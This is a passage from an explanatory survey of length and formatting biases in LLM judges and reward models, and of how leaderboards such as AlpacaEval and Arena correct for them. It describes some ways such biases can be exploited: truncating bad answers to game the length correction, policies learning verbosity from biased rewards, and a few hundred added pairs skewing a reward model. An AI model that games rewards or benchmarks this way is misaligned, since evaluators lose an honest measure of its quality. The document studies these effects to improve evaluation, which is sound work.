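Zhang and colleagues also compared translations of the same passage. A language model rephrased each reference translation five times, and the researchers kept pairs whose two versions differed in length but were equal in quality according to two bilingual raters. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

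| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

The preference for shorter translations is modest on average and varies greatly by language pair. CometKiwi chose the shorter version 75.7% of the time when translating from Japanese into English, but only 41.8% of the time from English into German. The length penalty is therefore much more consistent when a metric scores increasingly long texts than when it compares two versions of one text.

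The likely cause is a shortage of long, perfect translations in the training data. If each sentence has an independent chance e of containing an error, the chance that a translation of n sentences has none is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, 95% of one-sentence translations will be perfect, compared with 60% of ten-sentence translations and 13% of forty-sentence ones. A metric can fit such data well by predicting lower scores for all long texts, even those without errors. Zhang and colleagues found this link between length and errors in MetricX's training data. Making the metric larger did not reliably reduce its bias against long texts, but training it on errors relative to length brought its scores back into line with human scores.

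Reward models for maths might also come to prefer short answers without any overcorrection for verbosity. A longer solution has more steps that can go wrong, and in UltraInteract, a dataset that Dong's team used but Fein and colleagues did not examine, incorrect solutions are slightly longer than correct ones. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to treat length as a sign of error. That would explain why the Skywork models penalise verbose solutions in maths but not long answers on AlpacaEval, even if nobody had tried to correct them for verbosity. Training a reward model on maths pairs matched for length would show whether the penalty disappears.

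## What LLM judges prefer

When a reward model favours long or short answers, its developers can search the training pairs for the cause. An LLM judge has no preference pairs of its own, so researchers mostly study it by changing the length of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

### The first padding tests

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favor padded answers. They took answers that contained a list and added reworded copies of the items, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded answer over the original more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

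GPT-4 therefore looked almost immune, but repeated list items are easy to spot, and most long answers don't contain any. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested more ordinary text in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. A small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

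Saito and colleagues then compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's choices in the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4's agreement with people was 33 percentage points higher when they had chosen the longer answer than when they had chosen the shorter one. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 43 points. They conclude that GPT-4 favours long answers more than people do. This is plausible, but each pair had only one human label, and pairs where people chose the shorter answer may have been harder to judge.

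The preferred length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 favoured short news summaries when it graded them one at a time for faithfulness and coverage.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark that tests LLM judges for twelve biases, including verbosity. For the verbosity test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each of 500 maths and science questions, one clear and one muddled, and then padded the muddled one with redundant sentences. The robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the padding, ranged from 88.4% for Qwen2 to 97.7% for GPT-4o. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when they get the same prompt twice. With those changes subtracted, padding altered 2 to 11 verdicts in every 100.

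This test can miss a bias in either direction. If the clear answer is much better, a judge that prefers long answers will usually still choose it. A judge that penalises padding will look perfectly robust, because it had already rejected the answer that got longer. When Ye and colleagues varied the length of the padding, some judges became more favourable as the answers got longer, while others became less favourable to very wordy ones.

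### Five judges, two sets of results

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether LLM judges still have a verbosity bias. *Judging the Judges*, from April, reports a clear bias in three of five judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), from June, reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges. Those 21 include all five from the April study, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

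| Judge | Score on expanded answers (April) | Correlation on MT-Bench answers (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

For the April study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words. The expansions were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs where it picks the longer answer minus the share where it picks the shorter one. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.44 means it picks the longer answer 72% of the time.

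With only fifty pairs, the margin of error is about 0.28 in either direction for a judge that rarely calls ties. The scores for Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash might be. Those for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. Claude's score of −0.12, which *Judging the Judges* describes as a preference for concise answers, means that it picked the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one.

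There is also a problem with the pairs. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. The scores correctly count whichever answer was actually longer, but in these pairs the longer answer is the original, and the shorter one may be a failed rewrite. Suppose a judge chose the original in all 16 for that reason and split its choices evenly in the other 34. It would score +0.32 without any length bias, which is more than Gemini 2.5 Flash scored. Separate results for the two groups would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't give them. (Its list of main claims still includes a preference for concise answers in all five judges, apparently left over from an earlier analysis that confused length with position.)

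The study also includes 25 pairs that compare a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a less complete version cut to about 40% of its length. Llama chose the full answer 88% of the time, GPT-4o 96%, and the other three judges every time. A judge that responded only to length would also choose the full answer, so the result is mainly informative about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which choose longer answers when the extra text is needed.

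Norman and colleagues had LLM judges compare answers that different models had given to the same MT-Bench questions, without padding or cutting the answers. Each judge saw all 2,391 pairs in both orders. The researchers measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. These length figures use about 100,000 of the study's roughly 541,000 judgments.

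The two measures are more similar than they look. If a judge declares no ties and the longer answer comes first half the time, the April score equals the correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins. Norman and colleagues instead correlate verdicts with the size of the length difference. For a judge whose verdicts depend only on which answer is longer, this would lower the result by about a fifth if the length differences follow a normal distribution, and by more if a few are very large. Switching measures would not explain a drop from 0.44 to 0.001.

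The type of pair should matter more, because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 72% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of 0.94 points. If the difference in quality, q, varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points and is unrelated to length, then on average

$$P(\text{longer answer wins}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(q + 0.94)\big] \approx 0.61$$

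The score falls from +0.44 to about +0.22, so a real bias would look half as strong on ordinary answers. The lower score would still be about 200 times the correlation that Norman and colleagues report for Llama.

Differences in the instructions are harder to assess. The April study describes its basic prompt as a minimal request for a verdict with reasoning. Norman and colleagues used a single template for pairwise comparisons and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Neither description mentions length. Different wording might well change a judge's preference for long answers, but it is unlikely to bring that preference so close to zero in 21 different judges.

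Even an unbiased judge would probably show a higher correlation between length and verdict on these pairs, since stronger models' answers tend to be both better and longer. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 even after making summaries almost equal in length. If the true correlations were all zero, chance would typically move each estimate by about 0.02 in either direction, yet 18 of the 21 are below 0.005 and none is negative. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results should be somewhat alike, but these are suspiciously close.

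One possible cause is how the calculation combines the two orders. If it reverses the verdict when the answers swap places but doesn't reverse the length difference, a preference for long answers will count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two will roughly cancel out for every judge. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check with the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release.

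The April study suggests that Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer the longer of two answers with similar content, although the faulty pairs make the size of the preference uncertain. It doesn't show how often length would decide between answers of different quality. If the June study's figures are right, length hardly predicts verdicts on MT-Bench with one particular prompt. Norman and colleagues explicitly don't claim that verbosity bias has disappeared elsewhere, but the evidence is too weak to support their recommendation that people checking a judge stop prioritizing verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts.

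### Padding the better answer

Newer judges may have the opposite bias, which CALM's original test can't easily detect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used CALM in October to compare seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes it much cheaper to run. Most of the eight are language models fine-tuned for this purpose.

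Lukassen and colleagues repeated CALM's test, which pads the worse answer, and added a version that pads the better one. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often judges chose an answer after it was padded.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
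| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Typed decision models (median) | 0 | −4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding in both better and worse answers. The five judges from 2026 penalise padding, but the effect is only obvious when the better answer is padded. They already choose the better answer at least 94% of the time, so padding the worse answer can't make them reject it much more often.

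Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if padding clearly changes more than 5 verdicts in 100, beyond those that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. When the better answer is padded, all five of the 2026 LLM judges and three of the eight typed decision models (Jev, Kev and D1) show a bias. When the worse answer is padded, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and one typed decision model, Clef Flash, show a bias, and both favor the padded answer.

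Counting changed verdicts can understate the effect of padding on a typed decision model. Padding the better answer changed 9% of Jev's verdicts but lowered the probability it assigned to that answer by 0.16 on average. If a developer used that probability as a training reward, the shift would matter even where the verdict stayed the same.

It is less clear whether the 2026 judges are wrong to penalise padding. The two answers in each pair are both correct and differ mainly in clarity, so padding the clear one may remove the main reason to prefer it. One padded answer begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost", and some readers might reasonably prefer the muddled answer. Human ratings of the padded pairs would help separate justified changes in the judges' preferences from bias, especially since people often preferred the shorter version when Bharadwaj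 and colleagues lengthened answers by rewriting them.

The questions are also all maths and science problems, similar to those on which newer reward models give long solutions lower scores, so this test doesn't show whether the same judges would penalise padding in an essay or in advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers in *Judging the Judges* and Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised padding here, but this difference may not reflect a change over time, because the first comparison used elaboration and the second used redundant sentences.

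Like a reward model, an LLM judge can penalise padding without favouring plain language. In one of CALM's pairs, the worse answer calls a longer walk through a zoo "an elongated duration of ambulation". A judge that chose this answer because the better one was padded would not be choosing the plainer text.

Some LLM judges seem to prefer markdown, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose. *Judging the Judges* also compared the two formats using the same content. On the same scale as before, four of the judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. Two annotators, one of them the paper's author, is a very small sample, but the difference is large. In ordinary answers, this preference could be mistaken for verbosity bias.

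### Telling judges to ignore length, or letting them reason

Every judge in the October study received this instruction from CALM's prompt: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding and the 2026 judges penalised it, so the instruction isn't enough to prevent bias in either direction.

The sentence may still help, but testing this would require running the same judge on the same pairs with and without it. It could also make some judges worse by causing them to overcorrect against long answers.

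Ye and colleagues suggest asking a model to look for bias before the judging begins. In their test on prompts that contained padded answers, GPT-4-Turbo identified the verbosity problem in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in all of them. A useful detector would also have to avoid flagging long answers that need their length, and these rates don't measure that.

Letting a judge reason before it decides looks more promising at first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. Another model padded the rejected answers in pairs from two RewardBench categories, Chat Hard and Reasoning. The judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

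However, reasoning made this judge more consistent in general. Jayarao and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. This gives a rough baseline for how easily the judge changes its mind:

| Average of Chat Hard and Reasoning | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with an irrelevant sentence | 84.3% | 92.8% |
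| Consistency with padding | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Difference (points) | 10.4 | 9.4 |

On average, padding did more damage than the irrelevant sentence, by about the same amount with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the gap narrowed from 25 points to 17 on Chat Hard, but on the Reasoning subset padding went from doing slightly less damage than the irrelevant sentence to doing slightly more. The comparison is approximate because the padding test used only pairs with verifiable answers, but most of the 10-point gain seems to come from the judge becoming steadier rather than better at ignoring length.

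*Judging the Judges* found that reasoning before the verdict strengthened the preference for long answers in most cases. The table repeats the scores from the 50 expanded pairs and adds scores for two other prompts. One requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The other also requires scores on five criteria, and the judge evaluates each pair twice, once with the answers in each order.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Analysis first | Analysis, criteria and both orders |
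|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

When the judges wrote an analysis first, four of the five moved towards longer answers and none moved away. The average score rose from +0.18 to +0.30. Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, though GPT-4o's is harder to dismiss as chance. A judge that analyzes each answer step by step may find more strengths in the longer one. The five criteria could add to this effect, since they include completeness and depth of reasoning. Presenting the answers in both orders can cancel a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for the longer one.

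The October results also do little to suggest that reasoning will solve the problem. All five judges from 2026 wrote a short explanation before the verdict and penalised padding on the better answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also used a low level of hidden reasoning, which was switched off for the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol penalised padding the most.

Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the answers before judging them, its agreement with human raters on MT-Bench rose from 58% to 65%. Human raters often favour long answers, so a stronger preference for length could have contributed to that gain. But Claude also improved from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. It did so even though its score on the expanded answers moved from −0.12 to +0.06, so better accuracy on a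 general test is not evidence that a judge favours long answers less.

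## How length changes benchmark results

A judge that favours long answers can still rank models in the right order. A benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts for each model, so the ranking changes only if the judge's errors help some models more than others.

### When a bias changes the order

Suppose a judge gives the longer of two answers an advantage of 1 point in log-odds, the scale used in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that is 1 point better than the baseline should win 73% of comparisons. If its answers are longer than the baseline's half the time and shorter the other half, it wins 88% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 69% overall. The bias adds error and narrows the model's lead, but it does the same to every model with a similar mix of lengths, so the better models still rank higher.

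If the model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, it wins 88% of all comparisons. That puts it above a model that is 2 points better than the baseline but has a mix of lengths, which wins only 84%. Adding more prompts doesn't help. With the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, chance typically moves a win rate by less than 2 points, but an advantage that points the same way on every prompt never averages out. (With a judge that penalises length, as some newer ones do, the longer model would lose ground instead.)

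Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, converted conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and had language models that process audio choose the better spoken reply. They tested for verbosity bias on pairs that people had called a tie and in which one reply was at least five tokens longer. Every judge preferred the longer reply more often than chance would explain. Despite this bias, GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts produced a ranking of the chatbots close to the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

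Manakul and colleagues explain that the bias mainly affects replies of similar quality, that ties make up only about 20% of their data, and that the bias doesn't favour specific models. The last point matters more, because even a small advantage can move a model past a close rival if that model always receives it. The human voters may also have rewarded length, in which case a judge with the same bias would reproduce their ranking.

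A judge with a high rank correlation may still be unsuitable for training. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* distinguishes accuracy on individual pairs from rank correlation across models, and suggests that accuracy may be the better guide for training. A policy can still learn to write more from errors that cancel out in a ranking, because training uses each comparison.

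### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Some models do write much more than others, and AlpacaEval's judge rewarded them for it. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They start with the judge's verdicts on more than 120 models, and fit a logistic regression that predicts each verdict:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

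Here m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The formula has three parts:

- θ is a model's general strength.
- The middle term is the effect of length. It takes the difference between the two answers' lengths and divides it by s, the standard deviation of such differences for this pair of models. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
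- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ measures how much a model's results depend on it.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

When two models are equally good, the strength and difficulty terms cancel. If φ is 1 and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%. At two standard deviations, the predicted win rate is only 72%. Setting the length term to zero gives σ(0), or 50%, which is the correct win rate for equally good models.

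The regression estimates φ by comparing instructions where the tested model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions where it wrote less. If a model's answers were always longer by exactly the same amount, the regression could not make this comparison and would attribute the effect of the extra length to the model's strength. The problem is milder when a model's answers are almost always longer, but the estimate for equal lengths then rests on few examples.

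Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the older scores. Readers can still interpret the corrected number as an ordinary win rate.

The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that its losses coincide with short answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. To counter this, they added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The corrected rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

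### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues asked several models for concise, standard and detailed answers. A good correction for length should bring the scores for concise and detailed answers closer together.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Difference (points) | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
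| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |

The correction works well for Mixtral and for the November version of GPT-4, which is also the baseline, but it does less for the other two models. Claude 2.1's scores still span 12 points, compared with 15 before. Dubois and colleagues report that the variation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but that figure is relative to the size of the scores, and most of the scores rose, which by itself lowers the percentage. The remaining variation may be bias that the correction missed, or the detailed answers may be better for reasons other than their length.

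The leaderboard changed considerably after the correction for length. The June version of GPT-4 wrote an average of 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline and 2,616 for a Mistral-based model from Snorkel AI. Before the correction, the Snorkel model led GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%. Afterwards, GPT-4 was marginally ahead, by 30.2% to 30.0%, and had climbed 20 places.

The models that fell furthest were mostly open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. It could also have happened unintentionally, since training with a reward model that has a verbosity bias will lengthen a policy's answers regardless of the benchmark used later.

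In 2024, the length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of an improvement. Two simpler corrections reached 0.95 and 0.96. One averages a model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

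These results apply to one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and to models from early 2024. Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate. For example, Fein and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare the answers that repaired reward models had picked. AlpacaEval is now less useful as a leaderboard because its baseline dates from November 2023, and today's leading models would beat it so often that their scores would cluster near 100%.

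### Matching the reference answer's length

Hu and colleagues argue that preventing the length difference is better than correcting for it afterwards. In their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. If the tested model writes 450 words, the judge compares its answer with the reference from the 400-to-600-word band.

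They tested this on three sets of GPT-4's answers: the brief set and the comprehensive set described earlier, and a third written with a "Quality Enhancement" prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. People compared each set with AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answers and with the length-matched ones.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Brief | Comprehensive | Quality Enhancement |
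|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary reference | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| People, length-matched reference | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| AdapAlpaca | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long. The second row is closer to that situation than the first, and the length-controlled win rate differs from people's choices there by only 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable because it differs from the first row by 7 to 24 points, but people saw answers of different lengths in that row. AdapAlpaca differs from the second row by only about 1 point, but it has an advantage because its judge and the people in that row were given the same kind of pairs.

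The length-matched references have their own problems. GPT-4 wrote them to a word limit, so an 800-word reference for a simple question may be mostly padding and easy to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing an answer's length can change its quality. The length bands are also so wide that a 210-word answer can be paired with a 390-word one.

Matching lengths also removes any penalty for answering at the wrong length. In one example, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive, and the model replies with an essay of about 600 words. GPT-4 rated the essay above the shorter ordinary reference, while people preferred the reference. AdapAlpaca replaces the reference with an equally long essay. GPT-4's choice between the two essays then matches the human choice, but the person who asked would probably have wanted neither.

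AdapAlpaca can help show how much of a gain from training comes with extra length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 before and after DPO, which made the models' answers 39% to 45% longer. The largest model gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, while the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the references were about as long as the answers.

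### Correcting human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has a similar problem, because people often favour longer answers too. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

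β is a model's strength and z lists the differences in style between the two answers. The original version used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The regression estimates the weights γ together with the models' strengths, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

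This correction gives length the same weight for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's. That makes it harder for one developer to manipulate, since cutting off a model's bad answers would barely change a weight estimated from everyone's votes. But it also penalizes length equally for every model, whether or not the extra words are useful.

Length was the most important of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

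Arena-Hard has since adopted the same kind of correction. It had none when Dong and colleagues used it, and their length penalty lowered the policy's score on Arena-Hard while raising it on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Because an LLM judges Arena-Hard's responses, the correction's weights reflect that judge's preferences instead of people's. They would need re-estimating whenever the judge changes, especially now that some judges penalise padding.

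Arena still used style control in its rankings in 2026, according to its *FAQ*, but not on every leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying it to the search leaderboard by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. This is a good reason not to apply one task's length correction to another. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique as style control to correct for two other biases in a new source of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

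Other leaderboards also control for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a human-vote ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

### When longer answers are better

The main objection to all these corrections is that length is often related to quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Users then vote for these answers because of the explanation, but the regression attributes some of those votes to length.

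In the worked case above, the model with longer answers had an advantage of 0.76 because the judge favored length. Suppose instead that the judge has no length bias, and the whole advantage comes from useful explanations that appear only in the longer answers. The verdicts could be the same, and the regression would again reduce the win rate from 68% to 50%, even though 68% would now be correct. No correction based on length and verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases.

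Hu and colleagues' results suggest this may happen in practice. The Quality Enhancement prompt got a length-controlled win rate of 49.4%, which would mean it had not improved GPT-4's answers. But people chose those answers over references of similar length 58.9% of the time. The regression may have removed some real quality from the score, although the length-matched references may also have been weaker than the ordinary ones.

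A length-corrected score compares models as if their answers were equally long, which is a narrower comparison than which model is better. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption, and a benchmark can publish the raw and corrected scores side by side. The raw score alone is too easy to change. With the Quality Enhancement prompt, Llama-3-70B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34% to 57%, above the 50% that GPT-4 gets without it. Someone choosing between the two models would not want their ranking to depend on a paragraph of instructions that anyone can add.

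This reply justifies reporting a corrected score, but not treating it as a measure of quality. Agreement with Arena votes doesn't show that the score measures quality either, because the voters have their own preferences about length and style. Li and colleagues say they hope to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of content if they changed only one of them.

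Another option is to measure substance directly, as Arena's factuality leaderboard, launched in July 2026, does by checking the claims in models' answers. The announcement says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since clear communication is part of a good answer. It describes the deeper worry as style hiding errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* presents two adjustments as responses to the same concern: style control, which estimates how much presentation influences votes, and the factuality adjustment, which checks for mistakes.

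Unlike style control, a factuality check can distinguish a long, accurate explanation from a long, inaccurate one. But it doesn't catch accurate padding, such as the same correct fact repeated three times, so a leaderboard needs another measure to discourage it.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Correcting for length alone leaves other biases in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied formatting and tone. In one of their examples, two models had to choose a category for a headline. Both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold.

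One test compared answers with and without a given formatting feature, using 200 answers for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose answers with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.75% and with lists 75.75%. Dong and colleagues' reward model chose answers with bold text 95.5% of the time but those with emojis only 15%. ArmoRM was close to neutral on lists, at 50.5%, but chose answers with bold text 98% of the time. Subtracting verbosity from its other scores had therefore not made it neutral about formatting.

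People also seem to like formatting, though less than GPT-4 does. In a set of Arena votes, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. In AlpacaEval's data, where GPT-4 is the judge, the figures were 32.1% and 9.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and GPT-4, because one answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from the same strong baseline model, so that model's formatting will appear often among the winners.

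Zhang and colleagues found that many high-ranking models on AlpacaEval format their answers heavily. Google's Gemma-2-9B used bold text in 87% of its answers, and a version with further preference training did so in 96%. Together with GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, this suggests that formatting helped such models rank higher, but it doesn't show by how many places. The length-controlled win rate would remove this advantage only where formatting comes with length. Dubois and colleagues note that one could add formatting to their regression as another term.

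Formatting probably matters most when the models compared are similar in quality, as length does. Liu (2026) concluded this in a blog post analysing 140,000 Arena votes.

A reward model can pick up such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, none of which contained any of the features they were studying. A reward model trained on these pairs chose answers with lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one didn't:

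| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Answers with lists preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | 79.5% |

For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

How the data were filtered helps explain why so few pairs were enough. No answer in the original data had a list, so the reward model's only direct evidence about whether lists are good or bad came from the added pairs, which all pointed the same way. In an ordinary dataset, lists appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so a hundred one-sided pairs would probably have a much smaller effect. The experiment shows that deleting every example of a feature is a poor defence, because a small amount of later evidence can then sway the reward model.

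The bias then affected which answers the reward model selected. Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training with DPO also made both features more common, and repeated rounds had a larger effect than a single round with the same number of prompts.

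Reward models now influence public rankings as well as training. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, in which a reward model trained on millions of human comparisons supplies votes on new models until enough people have voted. For models released after April 2026, the rank correlation between AutoEval and live votes was above 0.98. That is strong evidence that the rankings agree overall, but a few models with unusually long or heavily formatted answers could still be ranked wrongly. Arena doesn't discuss length in its description of AutoEval. If the reward model favours length more than Arena's users do, style control based mainly on human votes would remove only part of the advantage longer answers get, and a verbose new model would rank too high until enough people had voted.

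## Correcting rewards for length, and the side effects

Unlike a leaderboard, which can correct for length after votes are collected, a reward needs correcting before training starts, because adjusting the scores afterwards won't shorten the answers of a policy that has already learned to write more. The simplest method is a length penalty like the one Dong and colleagues used, but a fixed penalty per character can easily be too large or too small. Researchers have since tried changing the reward model's structure, its training pairs and the scores it outputs.

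### Separating length inside the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads instead of one. One head produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of the two, so together they have to predict people's choices. A second loss divides the work between them:

$$L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

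Here ρ is the correlation with length ℓ across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights towards right angles, so that they use different directions in the network's activations. After training, developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

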